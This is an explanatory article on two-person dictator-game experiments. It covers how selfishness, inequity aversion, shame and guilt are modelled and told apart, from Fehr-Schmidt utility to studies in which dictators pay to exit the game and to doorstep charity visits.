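# Selfishness, inequity aversion and shame aversion in two-person allocation experiments

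## What are these experiments, and what would each kind of person do in them?

The dictator game is an experiment in which one person, the dictator, divides a sum of money between herself and a recipient who has no say, and the experimenter pays out the split. Economists use it to study why people share when nothing obliges them to. Daniel Kahneman devised an early version in the 1980s, and in 1994 Robert Forsythe and colleagues introduced the two-person form that is now standard.

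The rules are kept simple to remove selfish reasons for sharing. In the related ultimatum game, the recipient can reject an offer and leave both players with nothing, so a player may make a generous offer just to avoid rejection. The recipient in the dictator game cannot reject the division. Experimenters also usually keep the players anonymous to each other and have them play only once. Fehr and Charness (2024) explain in *Social Preferences*, a survey of three decades of such experiments, that these conditions rule out sharing in the hope of a later favour or a better reputation. Under these rules, a dictator who wants only money should keep all of it.

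Many dictators share anyway. They may dislike unequal outcomes, or they may dislike being seen to choose them. The difference matters because a dictator who shares only when others are watching will keep the money when no one is.

An allocation is a pair of payoffs with the dictator's listed first, so (7,3) gives her 7 and the recipient 3. A menu is the set of allocations she must choose from. If she divides £1 in steps of 10p, her menu has eleven allocations, from (1,0) to (0,1). Experimenters can also offer menus of just two or three allocations, and they separate motives largely by changing which allocations are on the menu.

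### What people give

Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-study of 131 papers found that dictators gave away 28.3% of the money on average. Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025) use this figure as their laboratory benchmark in *Paying £1(£5) or Nothing in Dictator Games*. Fehr and Charness give a lower typical figure, around 20%, but they take it from older sources. Zhang and Ortmann re-analysed Engel's meta-study in 2014 and found it robust with one exception, according to FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a catalogue of replications. Engel had found no significant effect of letting the dictator also take money from the recipient, but Zhang and Ortmann found that this option significantly lowers giving, even though the dictator can still give any amount that was possible without it.

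In *Gender differences in dictator giving* (2025), Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues had 1,161 students at Jaume I University in Spain each divide €10. The students gave away 31% on average, with women giving 35% and men 25%. Of the women, 91.9% gave something, compared with 74.5% of the men. The most common gift was exactly half among women and nothing among men.

Everyone in the Spanish experiment played both roles, with different partners, and a random draw decided which role counted for payment. This might make people more generous, because they can picture themselves as the recipient, or less generous, because they feel less responsible for what the other person gets. Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues did not try to find out which. The answer might affect how much people gave, but it does not affect their comparison of women and men.

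The size of the stake matters too, at least online. Brañas-Garza and colleagues recruited 1,195 people in Britain to divide £1. The mean gift was about 42%, more than 60% gave exactly half, and only about 10% gave nothing. Only a third were certain to be paid; the others had a one-in-ten chance of payment or made a hypothetical choice, but average giving was nearly identical across the three groups. An equal split of £1 costs the giver only 50p. When the researchers raised the sum to £5 in a smaller replication, people with certain payment gave 31.4%, while the hypothetical group still gave about 41%. At £5 the British participants behaved much like the Spanish students.

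So the rate of generosity varies between samples, but across them most people give something and equal splits are common. Fehr and Charness conclude from a much wider set of experiments that purely self-interested people are a minority, although they are more than half of the participants in some of the student samples reviewed.

### One choice, several motives

Hashidate and Yoshihara (2020), in *Social Preferences and Deliberately Stochastic Behavior*, reduce the problem to the menu {(10,0),(5,5)}, where the dictator either keeps everything or shares equally. Both allocations have the same total, so a wish to enlarge the total cannot affect the choice.

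A selfish person ranks allocations only by her own payoff. She chooses (10,0) because it gives her 10 rather than 5.

An inequity-averse person dislikes payoff differences, whether she is behind or ahead. She dislikes the unequal allocation itself, so the gap would make (10,0) worse for her even if a computer imposed it. From the menu {(10,0),(5,5)}, she chooses the equal split if removing the gap of 10 is worth more to her than the 5 she gives up.

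A shame-averse person doesn't want others to see her choose an allocation that is worse, by some norm, than another she could have chosen. If the computer imposed (10,0), she would happily keep the 10, because she had no alternative. If she could choose (5,5) instead and someone would learn her choice, she would feel ashamed to keep the 10. She shares if she would give up more than 5 to avoid that shame.

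The inequity-averse and the shame-averse dictator may therefore both take (5,5), and an experimenter who sees only the choice learns only that something mattered more to the dictator than 5 units of money. It could be the gap between the payoffs, the shame, or both together when neither would have been enough alone. For example, if the gap bothers her as much as losing 3 units would, and the shame as much as losing another 3, she gives up 5 to avoid what feels as bad as losing 6. Plain goodwill towards the recipient could also produce the same choice.

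The selfish-looking choice is ambiguous as well. Someone who mildly dislikes inequality, and would pay 2 but not 5 to remove the gap, takes (10,0) just as a selfish person does. Fehr and Charness therefore favour experiments that vary the price of helping. We can call a person selfish much more confidently if she will not help even when it costs her almost nothing than if she only declined to give up half her money.

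Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues asked dictators to explain their decisions, and 79% cited "rationality" rather than any emotion. Only 7% named a negative emotion, mostly greed, so guilt, fear and regret together were the stated reason for about 2% at most. This low figure is not evidence that guilt hardly matters, because a dictator who gives half to avoid feeling guilty has no guilt to report afterwards. Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues also warn that people gave their reasons after deciding, so the choice may have influenced the answer.

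### Guilt, shame and the line between them

Economists usually treat shame as dependent on other people knowing what one did, and guilt as discomfort at one's own conduct that a person can feel even if nobody else ever finds out. Hashidate and Yoshihara make this distinction, following work in psychology from the 1980s. It is easy to use in an experiment because the experimenter can hide or reveal a choice but cannot directly observe a feeling.

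Many psychologists now distinguish shame from guilt differently. In the dominant view among them, which *When style meets strategy* restates, shame goes with a judgement on the self ("I am a bad person") and guilt with a judgement on an act ("I did something bad"). A dictator who keeps the 10 might think that she is a greedy person, or that this was a mean thing to do to a stranger, and she could think either even if she were alone. The article adds that more recent work treats the two emotions as overlapping and dependent on context.

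Miceli and Castelfranchi (2018) reject both tests in *Reconsidering the Differences Between Shame and Guilt*. They challenge the public/private test with evidence that people feel both emotions alone as well as in company, and they argue that someone can be ashamed even when certain of never being found out. They accept that public exposure goes with shame more often than with guilt. They challenge the self/act test by observing that people feel guilty for being cowardly or selfish, which is a judgement on the self, and that shame can concern one particular defect rather than the whole person. They propose that shame concerns inadequacy, or failing to be the person one wants to be, while guilt concerns harm for which one holds oneself responsible.

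They also insist that a person feels shame only when she accepts the standard by which others judge her. On this view, a son who fears his parents' disapproval but thinks their expectations are foolish is afraid, not ashamed. If that is right, some of what economists call shame aversion is fear of disapproval or embarrassment, and experiments miss some real shame because the people who feel it would share in private too. The public/private test is still useful for predicting who will share in private, because it separates motives that depend on an audience from motives that do not. It is less reliable for identifying the emotions behind those motives.

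Economists use the word "guilt" in three senses in this literature. In the best-known model of inequity aversion, by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt (1999), one parameter measures how strongly a person dislikes having a higher payoff than the other person. Economists often call it the guilt parameter, but it is a weight on the payoff gap and applies whether or not the person feels guilty. Hashidate and Yoshihara use "guilt" in the Fehr-Schmidt sense in one footnote and for the private emotion a few notes later.

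The remaining sense is a dislike of disappointing people. Pierpaolo Battigalli and Martin Dufwenberg formalized it, and Fehr and Charness explain their theory with the example of a waiter. He expects a tip of y, and the customer believes that he expects it but leaves a smaller amount x. Guilt lowers her utility by γ(y − x), where γ measures how sensitive she is to letting others down. In {(10,0),(5,5)}, the dictator's guilt depends on what she thinks the recipient expects. Suppose she thinks he sees a 50% chance that she will share, so that he expects 2.5 on average. Taking (10,0) then lowers her utility by 2.5γ, and she shares if γ is above 2. If she thinks he expects nothing, (10,0) causes her no guilt of this kind, but the Fehr-Schmidt penalty for being ahead by 10 is unchanged.

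Researchers have tested this idea by telling dictators what their recipients expect, with mixed results. Some experiments found that dictators gave more when recipients expected more, and others found no relation. Even a positive result can be interpreted in two ways, because learning what one recipient expects also suggests what people in general consider proper. James Andreoni and Justin Rao let recipients ask for a particular amount. Recipients who asked for more tended to receive more, up to an equal division, but dictators gave considerably less to those who asked for more than half. If dictators were moved only by a dislike of disappointing people, requests for more than half would also have led to larger gifts. Fehr and Charness conclude that this kind of guilt is best understood as a mechanism that enforces social norms, and that the norms determine which expectations deserve respect.

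### Whose standard?

A personal norm is a person's own standard of which allocation is right, whether or not others share it. A social norm is a standard that people believe others in their group hold or follow. Suppose a dictator thinks that money she gets by luck is hers to keep, but also believes that nearly everyone in the room would think badly of her for keeping all 10. Then (10,0) is fine by her personal norm, but the social norm requires (5,5). She may well share in public and keep the money in private without feeling guilty, and Miceli and Castelfranchi would say she was never ashamed.

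The opposite case is also possible. A dictator may think an equal split is right even though everyone in her group expects people to keep what they can, and she may then share whether or not anyone is watching. Norms also don't have to favour sharing. Hashidate and Yoshihara point out that if most people predict that dictators will choose (9,1) from the menu {(9,1),(5,5)}, a dictator may be able to choose it without shame.

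*Perceived Social Norms and Information Disclosure* (2026) builds this separation into a model in which a person weighs her material payoff against departures from the social norm as she perceives it. Her personal values may be systematically related to that perceived norm but differ from it. Fehr and Charness similarly distinguish self-image, which rests on the kind of person someone wants to be, from social image, which rests on the prevailing norms, and they expect the two to favour the same behaviour much of the time. Hashidate and Yoshihara do not distinguish personal from social norms in their model. This is harmless if the only question is how some norm ranks the allocations on a menu, but it matters a good deal when the experimenter hides choices, because a person's own standard still applies when nobody can see what she chooses.

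### How to tell the motives apart

To learn more than a single choice can show, researchers can vary whether anyone observes the choice, ask people which menu they would rather face, and add an option to a menu to see how often people choose the original ones. The table gives the predicted results of the first two methods for {(10,0),(5,5)}, assuming that each motive is strong enough to outweigh 5 units of money and that nobody sees which menu the person picks.

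| Motive | Choice when observed | Choice when hidden | Would she rather face {(10,0)} alone or {(10,0),(5,5)}? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfishness | (10,0) | (10,0) | Indifferent |
| Inequity aversion | (5,5) | (5,5) | {(10,0),(5,5)} |
| Shame aversion | (5,5) | (10,0) | {(10,0)} alone |
| Guilt, as a private emotion | (5,5) | (5,5) | Depends on whether avoiding the longer menu also makes her feel guilty |

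Hiding the dictator's choice identifies shame-averse people but doesn't distinguish guilt from inequity aversion. Letting the dictator choose between menus also identifies shame-averse people, because only they are sure to prefer a menu without the equal split. An inequity-averse person who intends to choose (5,5) has no reason to give it up. A person prone to guilt may or may not want to remove it, since she may feel guilty about avoiding the option to share.

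Choice frequencies matter because people who face the same menu repeatedly do not always pick the same allocation, so each allocation has some probability of being chosen. Hashidate and Yoshihara propose starting with the menu {(4,4),(5,2)} and then adding (6,1). The addition does not change the payoff gaps in (4,4) and (5,2), but (5,2) is no longer the most selfish option.

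## How does dislike of inequality explain sharing?

By the 1990s experimenters had seen people give money away in dictator games and reject low offers in ultimatum games at a cost to themselves, yet behave quite selfishly in experimental markets. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, argued that inequity aversion could account for most of this. Inequity-averse people give when they are ahead, and they reject offers that would leave them far behind. In a competitive market no single trader can prevent an unequal result, so even inequity-averse people behave selfishly.

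If x1 is the dictator's payoff and x2 the recipient's, her utility is

U = x1 − a·max(x2 − x1, 0) − b·max(x1 − x2, 0).

A person who dislikes inequality values her own money but subtracts a penalty for any gap between her payoff and the other person's. The penalty is *a* times the gap when she has less and *b* times the gap when she has more. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.3, the allocation (10,0), where her payoff is listed first, is worth 10 − 3 = 7 to her, and (4,6) is worth 4 − 2 = 2.

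A person who is ahead and has b = 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and handing it over. With b = 1 she would be willing to throw a dollar away to reduce her lead, which Fehr and Schmidt find implausible, so they require b to be below 1. They also rule out negative values of b because, although they believe some people enjoy being ahead, such people have almost no effect on the outcomes of the games they study. They set no upper limit on a. Someone with a = 4 who is behind will give up $1 to take $1.25 away from the person ahead, and rejections of nearly equal ultimatum offers suggest that a few people feel this strongly. They also assume that a is at least as large as b.

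### Half or nothing

On the menu {(10,0),(5,5)}, the equal split is worth 5 to the dictator because there is no gap between the payoffs. Keeping everything puts her 10 ahead, so (10,0) is worth 10 − 10b. She prefers the equal split when 5 > 10 − 10b, which means b > 1/2. The value of a doesn't matter, because neither allocation puts her behind.

Now suppose she can divide $10 as she likes and gives away g. Up to the equal split she keeps 10 − g and is ahead by 10 − 2g, so

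U = 10 − g − b(10 − 2g) = 10(1 − b) + (2b − 1)g.

Each dollar she gives costs her $1 and closes the gap by $2, which is worth 2b to her. She therefore gives $5 if b is above 1/2 and nothing if b is below 1/2. She never gives more than half, because that would cost her money and leave her with less than the other person. If b is exactly 1/2, she is equally happy with any gift from nothing to $5, and only then could she give $2 or $3.

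In experiments, dictators often give an amount between nothing and half. Fehr and Schmidt cite the experiment by Forsythe and colleagues, in which about 20% gave nothing, 20% gave half and 60% gave an amount in between. In an experiment by James Andreoni and John Miller, about 40% gave nothing, 40% gave half and 20% gave an amount in between. Fehr and Schmidt accept that these data refute the prediction.

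To fit behaviour in ultimatum games, they assumed that 30% of people have b = 0, 30% have b = 0.25 and 40% have b = 0.6. In a dictator game, 40% of this population would give half and 60% would give nothing. The 40% matches the share of equal splits in Andreoni and Miller's experiment but is twice the share in Forsythe's. The prediction also leaves out everyone who gave something but less than half.

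Fehr and Schmidt's remedy is to let the dislike of being ahead grow faster as the gap widens. Suppose a dictator dividing $10 suffers a penalty of d²/24 when she is ahead by d. Keeping all $10 is then worth 10 − 100/24, or about 5.8, to her, and the equal split is worth 5. Giving $2 is worth 8 − 36/24 = 6.5, more than any other division. The first dollars she gives reduce the penalty most, and after $2, giving another dollar would reduce it by less than the dollar is worth to her. If she could choose only between (10,0) and (5,5), she would keep everything and look selfish.

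A squared penalty, however, cannot explain gifts of exactly half. When the gap is tiny, closing it is worth almost nothing to the giver, so she always stops a little short. A penalty with both a straight-line part and a squared part produces equal splits as well as smaller gifts, and Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest estimated a model of this kind in 2008. The extra flexibility makes the model harder to refute, because some curve will fit any gift up to half, whereas a gift of $2 contradicts the straight-line model.

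The two models also make different predictions about larger stakes. In the straight-line model, multiplying all the payoffs by five multiplies every utility by five, so a dictator should give the same fraction of £5 as of £1. With the squared penalty, she tolerates the same absolute gap at any stake, so she should give a larger fraction of £5. In the study by Brañas-Garza and colleagues, British participants who were certain to be paid gave a smaller fraction of £5 than of £1. The £5 sample was small, but the result fits better with a model that Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels published in 2000, in which a person cares about her own payoff and her share of the total. When the total grows, an unequal share is no more unpleasant than before, but she would have to give up more money to correct it.

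### Disliking the gap or wishing the recipient well

A dictator could also give half because she wants the recipient to have money. Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, concluded from their experiments that people care more about raising payoffs, especially low ones, than about reducing differences. Their model has a general form that covers both motives. Utility is a weighted average of the two payoffs, and the weight on the recipient's payoff can change with who is ahead:

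U = (1 − w)x1 + w·x2 when the dictator is ahead or level,

U = (1 − v)x1 + v·x2 when she is behind.

Setting w = b and v = −a gives the Fehr-Schmidt model. While the dictator is ahead, disliking the gap and valuing the recipient's payoff are mathematically equivalent. Anyone with w above 1/2 takes (5,5) over (10,0), whatever her reason. The two motives can be distinguished only when she is behind, because an inequity-averse person then wants the recipient to have less, whereas someone who values his payoff still wants him to have more.

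Charness and Rabin trace the well-wisher's weights to a concern for the total payoff and a concern for the worse-off person. Suppose the dictator gives half her weight to her own payoff and half to social welfare, and that social welfare is half the lower payoff plus half the total. Working this through gives the recipient's payoff a weight of w = 0.4 when he is the poorer of the two and v = 0.2 when he is the richer.

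About 220 students took part in 29 games and allocation tasks. In one task, the chooser picked between 400 for each person and 400 for themselves with 750 for the other person. In another, the chooser picked between 400 for each person and 375 for themselves with 750 for the other person. The table shows which option each type of chooser would pick.

| Type | w (ahead) | v (behind) | (400,400) or (400,750) | (400,400) or (375,750) |
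|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 | 0 | Indifferent | (400,400) |
| Competitive | Negative | Negative | (400,400) | (400,400) |
| Inequity-averse | Positive | Negative | (400,400) | (400,400) |
| Welfare-maximising | Positive | Positive | (400,750) | (375,750) if v is above 1/15 |

In the first task, 69% chose (400,750), so most of these students did not mind being behind enough to hold the other person back, even though doing so would have cost them nothing. Fehr and Charness point out that this is weak evidence of goodwill, since a selfish person would be indifferent and might also choose it. The second task is more informative because the unequal allocation costs the chooser 25. Half the students still took it, which neither inequity aversion nor selfishness can explain.

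It is less clear how far this result extends beyond students. Engelmann and Strobel (2004) ran similar tests with about 380 economics and business students and likewise found that inequality aversion mattered only where reducing inequality also helped the worst-off. Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2006) found that people who had not studied economics put considerably more weight on equality.

### Changing the price of giving

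An ordinary dictator game cannot show whether people care about the total payoff, because the total is fixed. In 2002, Andreoni and Miller separated concern for equality from concern for efficiency by varying the price of giving.

For example, suppose a dictator has 10 tokens, each worth $1 if she keeps it. If a token is worth $3 to the recipient, a dictator who wants the largest total passes all ten, leaving herself nothing and giving the recipient $30. One who wants equality passes only two and a half, so that each person gets $7.50. If a token is worth a third of a dollar to the recipient, the dictator who wants the largest total passes nothing, but the one who wants equality passes seven and a half, so that each person gets $2.50. So when giving becomes more expensive, a dictator who cares about the total passes fewer tokens, while one who cares about equality passes more.

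Varying the price of giving also helps to measure b. Passing a token costs the dictator $1 and gives the recipient p dollars, which narrows the gap by 1 + p dollars, so an inequity-averse dictator equalises when b exceeds 1/(1 + p). The threshold is 1/4 when p is 3, 1/2 when p is 1, and 3/4 when p is 1/3. A dictator who equalises when p is 3 but keeps everything when p is 1 must have b between 1/4 and 1/2.

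Andreoni and Miller described each person's choices by a utility function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES), which has one parameter for the weight on the other person's payoff and another for how readily she gives up equality for a larger total payoff. She cares only about a weighted sum of the payoffs at one extreme of the second parameter, and only about the lower payoff at the other. Their estimates, and later ones by Fisman, Kariv and Markovits, varied greatly from person to person. But the function can't represent envy, because it never gives the other person's payoff a negative weight.

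A test by Rudolf Kerschbamer can detect envy by having participants choose repeatedly between an equal allocation and an unequal one whose payoffs change. Suppose a person is indifferent between (5,5) and (6,2). She needs an extra 1 to accept being 4 ahead, so b is 1/4. If she is also indifferent between (5,5) and (6,8), she needs an extra 1 to accept being 2 behind, so a is 1/2. Someone who would choose (4,8) over (5,5) gives up money to help a person who will end up richer than she is, so her weight v must be positive.

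### What the estimates show

Researchers estimate parameters from such choices in several ways. They can fit one pair of parameters to everyone's choices together, or fit a pair to each participant and report the average. They can also use a finite-mixture model, in which they assume that the population contains a few types and estimate each type's parameters and its share of the population.

In *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, Nunnari and Pozzi (2022) collected 289 estimates of a and b from 40 articles that used one of these methods. The weighted average is 0.47 for a (95% interval 0.30 to 0.64) and 0.33 for b (95% interval 0.27 to 0.40). Estimates with large negative values of a and wide margins of error are missing from the literature, which can be a sign of selective publication. After correcting for this, they still find both averages clearly above zero, at 0.34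 for a and 0.40 for b.

An average b of 0.33 is below the 1/2 needed for an equal split. Someone with this b would give up at most about 50 cents to get $1 to a poorer recipient, but choosing (5,5) over (10,0) means giving up a full dollar for each dollar the recipient gets. If everyone had this b, nobody would choose (5,5). The model can explain equal splits only because some people have a b well above the mean. In Fehr and Schmidt's assumed population, the average b is 0.315, close to the estimate, but 40% of people share equally.

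The assumption that people mind being behind more than being ahead is less well supported. Among the 140 pairs of estimates that Nunnari and Pozzi could compare, b (the dislike of being ahead) was at least as large as a (the dislike of being behind) in 83. The two parameters were almost uncorrelated, so someone who hates being behind is not especially likely to mind being ahead. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Social preferences or moral concerns*, found a similar pattern when they sorted people into three types and predicted their behaviour. Two of the types would reject low ultimatum offers, but as dictators one of these would give nothing and the other would give a substantial share.

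The estimates also depend on the kind of experiment. The unweighted average of a is higher in games where the other player also acts (0.63) than when one person simply chooses an allocation (0.12), while that of b is lower in games (0.11) than in individual choices (0.31). Nunnari and Pozzi suspect that a also reflects retaliation when an opponent can behave badly, and that b is higher in individual choices because the chooser alone is responsible for the result and may worry about how it makes her look. If they are right about b, part of what economists measure as dislike of inequality in dictator games is concern about image.

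In *Measuring Socially Appropriate Social Preferences*, Carpenter and Robbett (2022) tested a related possibility, that people share partly because they want to do what others consider appropriate. They had 399 people make 45 binary choices. In a third of these, the chooser got more than the recipient whichever option she picked. In another third she got less, and in the rest her choice determined who got more. Another 199 people rated how socially appropriate each option was. When Carpenter and Robbett estimated preferences from payoffs alone, the typical participant would give up $0.52 to raise a poorer person's payoff by $1. When they added the ratings to the model, the estimate fell to $0.32. So the wish to act appropriately accounted for a good part of the apparent concern for the recipient, but the larger part remained.

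### How many people are selfish?

Some recent work sorts people into types rather than describing an average person. Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2019), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, fitted a finite-mixture model to the choices of 160 students in Zurich, who repeated the experiment three months later. About 40% were strong altruists, who put a large positive weight on the other person's payoff whether they were ahead or behind. Another 50% were moderate altruists, who put a smaller positive weight on it, and about 10% disliked being behind but hardly cared about people who had less. No purely selfish type emerged, and the three types were stable over time.

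This doesn't mean that nearly all these students would share $10. A moderate altruist may pay a little to help someone a lot and still keep the whole $10, because an equal split requires a weight above 1/2. Carpenter and Robbett found the same three types among their online participants, but when they accounted for the ratings, the moderate altruists looked more like people who follow norms and also care about the total.

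Fehr and Charness compile studies that used Kerschbamer's test and three that used a statistical procedure to determine the number of types. The table gives the lowest and highest share of each type across the samples.

| Samples | Altruistic | Inequity-averse | Envious | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, Kerschbamer's test (5 samples) | 28–50% | 7–12% | 2–10% | 29–58% |
| General population, Kerschbamer's test (4 samples) | 12–47% | 23–68% | 8–14% | 5–20% |
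| General population, types found by the procedure (3 samples) | 30–34% | 37–51% | Not a separate type | 15–33% |

Students differ most from everyone else in inequity aversion, which is rare among students and common in the general population. This helps explain why the early student experiments made efficiency look so much more important than equality. Nunnari and Pozzi, however, found no significant difference between students and others in the average values of a and b. Most of their estimates came from students, so they had little power to detect a difference, and they warn against reading much into the comparison.

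The share of selfish people also depends on how selfishness is defined. Kerschbamer's test classifies someone as altruistic if she has a positive weight, however small, in one position and no negative weight in the other. The procedure used in the other three studies groups people by similarity, so its selfish group can include people who care slightly about the other person. In Denmark, the test classified 20% of one sample as selfish, while the grouping procedure classified about 33% of a different sample as selfish.

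Some people who keep the money may care about fairness but disagree about what is fair. Fehr and Schmidt treat an equal split as fair because participants enter the laboratory as equals and get their roles by chance. In an experiment that Cappelen and colleagues published in 2007, participants first made investments, with rates of return set by chance, and then divided the joint proceeds. The researchers estimated that 43.5% thought it fair to divide the proceeds equally, 38.1% thought it fair to divide them in proportion to what each person had invested, and 18.4% thought each person should keep what their own investment had produced, even if the return was due to luck. A participant in the last group who had produced all the proceeds could keep everything and consider that fair, but an experimenter who assumed that fair means equal would call her selfish.

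### Why adding an option should not matter

These models of selfishness, inequity aversion, envy and goodwill all assume that the utility of an allocation depends only on its payoffs, not on which other allocations were available. Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, call such preferences outcome-based.

The assumption restricts how a person's choice can change when the menu changes, provided that she always picks her favourite allocation and cares about final payoffs rather than about equality of expected payoffs before a lottery. Suppose an inequity-averse dictator picks (5,5) from {(10,0),(5,5)}, and the experimenter then adds (8,2). If her penalty for inequality is linear, her b is at least 1/2 and (8,2) is no better for her than (5,5). If the penalty is curved, she may switch to (8,2). Either way, the new option gives her no reason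 to switch to (10,0), because the gap in (10,0) is unchanged and she already preferred (5,5). Capraro and colleagues argue that real dictators break this rule when the option of taking money leads some of them to stop giving.

For the same reason, a longer menu can never make her worse off, since she can ignore the options she doesn't want. Some real dictators pay $1 to leave a $10 dictator game with (9,0), but she would not. If she wanted the money, she could stay and take (10,0), which is worth 10(1 − b) to her, while (9,0) is worth only 9(1 − b). If she preferred to share, she could choose (5,5), which she would value even more than (10,0).

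## Would people still share if nobody could find out?

In *What you don't know won't hurt me*, Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006) let dictators pay $1 to leave the game and keep the recipient from ever hearing about it, and about a third did.

### Paying to leave

In the first of two studies, 40 student dictators at Carnegie Mellon University each divided $10, in whole dollars, between themselves and an anonymous recipient. Their instructions said the recipient would afterwards get a full explanation of the game, even if the dictator gave nothing. After the dictators had written down their divisions, the experimenters unexpectedly offered each of them $9 instead. If a dictator accepted, the recipient would get nothing and never learn that there had been $10 to divide. The recipients had come to fill in paid surveys, so they had no reason to suspect they had missed anything. Eleven of the 40 dictators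 took the $9.

Leaving gives the dictator 9 and the recipient 0, or (9,0). A selfish dictator would prefer (10,0), and one who is altruistic or dislikes inequality would prefer (9,1), which gives her the same amount as leaving. Every dictator could have chosen either allocation a few minutes earlier, but only leaving kept the recipient from knowing about the decision.

Two of the eleven dictators who left had planned to keep all $10, so they gave up a dollar without changing what the recipient got. The other nine had planned a gift but left without giving it. They may simply have regretted their plan, since a dictator who had planned to give $5 gained $4 by leaving. Dana and colleagues also considered that dictators might want to escape responsibility, prefer not to have a choice, or accept the offer to leave because the experimenters seemed to expect it.

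A follow-up experiment tested these explanations by having 21 dictators play the same game and another 24 play a private version. In the private game, any gift reached the recipient with a note that thanked him for his time and called the money an additional payment. He never learned that another participant had chosen the amount.

| Version | Dictators | Planned a gift | Left for $9 | Left after planning a gift |
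|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 40 | 27 | 11 | 9 |
| Second study, ordinary game | 21 | 16 | 9 | 8 |
| Second study, private game | 24 | 13 | 1 | 0 |

If people left because of regret, responsibility or the experimenters' apparent wishes, they should have left the private game too, but only one did. The groups were small, but a difference between 43% and 4% is unlikely to be due to chance.

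In the private game, 13 of the 24 dictators gave something to a person who would never know there had been a giver, and none of the 13 took the gift back. The average gift was $1.79, compared with $2.67 in the ordinary game, and 46% of dictators gave nothing, compared with 24%. Hiding the game may have reduced giving, but with so few dictators the difference in average gifts could be due to chance. The experimenters could still see the choices, so some of the 13 may have given to look good to them.

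### How much people will pay, and who they are

An offer of $9 identifies only people who would pay at least $1 to leave the game. In *Is generosity involuntary?*, Broberg, Ellingsen and Johannesson (2007) instead asked each dictator for an exit price, the smallest sum she would accept to leave. A selfish person should ask for the whole endowment, since she can keep all of it by staying. Someone who prefers to share should ask for at least as much, because she would rather share the money than keep it all. Only 36% of participants named a price that fits either preference, and the average price was 82% of the endowment. If that 36% all asked for the full endowment or more, the others would have accepted about 72% or less on average. Many people would therefore give up much more than a tenth of the money to avoid the game.

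In *Sorting, Prices, and Social Preferences*, Lazear, Malmendier and Weber (2006) had 83 dictators in Barcelona and Berkeley divide €10 or $10. Another 85 could either do the same or take the full sum and leave, without the recipient finding out about the game. Counting those who left as giving nothing, dictators with the option to leave gave an average of €0.58 in Barcelona, compared with €1.87 for those without it, and $1.21 in Berkeley, compared with $2.00. The difference in giving is more informative than the number who left, because a selfish person gets the same money either way and might leave for no particular reason.

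Lazear and colleagues estimate that about a third of these people were willing sharers, who give even when they can leave. Another third were reluctant sharers, who give if they have to play but would rather avoid the game. The rest gave nothing in either case. In Pittsburgh, the researchers had 94 dictators play both versions. When they had to play, 74% gave something, but only 30% did when they could leave. Reluctant sharers were the largest part of this group, at 41%.

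Some people who made large gifts would still have preferred to leave the game. On average, though, the reluctant sharers in Pittsburgh gave $3.10 when they had to play, less than the $4.46 that willing sharers gave. Lazear and colleagues then raised the sum in the game above the $10 for leaving, to see who would come back. The reluctant sharers who had given least returned first, while those who had given $5 were much harder to tempt. With $11 in the game, players gave an average of $2.22, down from $2.88 when playing and leaving paid the same, because the extra dollar mainly attracted people who gave little.

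In half of the Pittsburgh sessions, dictators had to hand the recipient the sheet showing the gift. When dictators had to play, 81% gave in these sessions, compared with 67% in the anonymous sessions. When they could leave, 25% gave, compared with 35% in the anonymous sessions. Shame would produce this pattern, because facing the recipient makes keeping the money more embarrassing and leaving more attractive. However, the evidence is only suggestive, because the average amounts did not differ significantly between the two kinds of session.

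Some people value the opportunity to give. When Lazear and colleagues offered dictators $11 to leave a $10 game, 12 of 54 stayed and gave $3.50 on average. Neither selfishness nor shame can explain why they passed up an extra dollar to share.

A few dictators wanted the recipient to know that they had given nothing. In a further experiment, the recipients first decided whether to send the dictator $1 out of $2, without knowing that a $10 game would follow. Of the dictators who received nothing, 20% chose to play and then gave nothing, although they could have left with the same $10 without the recipient finding out. Only 3% of those who had received $1 did this. A dictator who wants to punish the recipient can do so by revealing what a shame-averse dictator would pay to hide.

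### At the front door

People avoid requests outside the laboratory too. DellaVigna, List and Malmendier sent fundraisers to 7,668 households in towns around Chicago for *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* (2012). The fundraisers collected for either a local children's hospital or an out-of-state charity that few residents knew. Some households got no warning. Others found a flyer on the doorknob a day ahead with the hour of the visit, and some of these flyers had a box to tick to decline the visit.

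Without a flyer, 41% of households opened the door. The plain flyer lowered this rate by 9%, and the flyer with the box lowered it by 23%. The plain flyer did not change how many people gave, perhaps because it helped eager donors be at home as well as helping reluctant ones avoid the visit. The flyer with the box reduced the number of donors by 28% for the hospital and by about 40% for the other charity. Almost all of the lost donations were of $10 or less. People who wanted to give but avoided the visit because they disliked talking to strangers could have donated by post or online, but only one household did.

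DellaVigna and colleagues combined these results with a separate experiment on how people value their time. They estimated that refusing in person felt as bad as losing $3.80 when the request was for the hospital and $1.40 when it was for the other charity. They also estimated that half of the donors would have preferred to avoid the fundraiser.

Shame may not explain all of this cost. About 12% of the households that could tick the box did so, even though the fundraiser, and possibly the neighbours, could see it. They apparently did not mind someone knowing that they had declined, but did not want to do it face to face. A flyer might also make a charity look less deserving, although this would not explain why only small donations fell.

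### Shame or fear of disappointing someone?

A dictator who leaves quietly prevents the recipient from thinking badly of her, but she also prevents him from being disappointed. The second motive is guilt in Battigalli and Dufwenberg's sense, and Dana and colleagues adapt it to a $10 dictator game. If *m* is the gift, *e* is the amount she thinks the recipient expects, and γ is her sensitivity to disappointing him, her utility is

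U = 10 − m − γ|e − m|.

Suppose she thinks he expects $5. Each dollar she gives, up to $5, costs her $1 and reduces her guilt by γ. If γ is above 1, she gives the full $5 and ends with a utility of 5. If γ is below 1, she gives nothing and ends with 10 − 5γ. If she leaves, he expects nothing, so her utility is 9.

She therefore leaves whenever γ is above 0.2. If γ is between 0.2 and 1, she would keep all $10 if she played, but she would rather pay $1 to leave, as two dictators did in the first study. If γ is above 1, she would give half if she played, so she gains even more from leaving because she ends up with $9 instead of $5.

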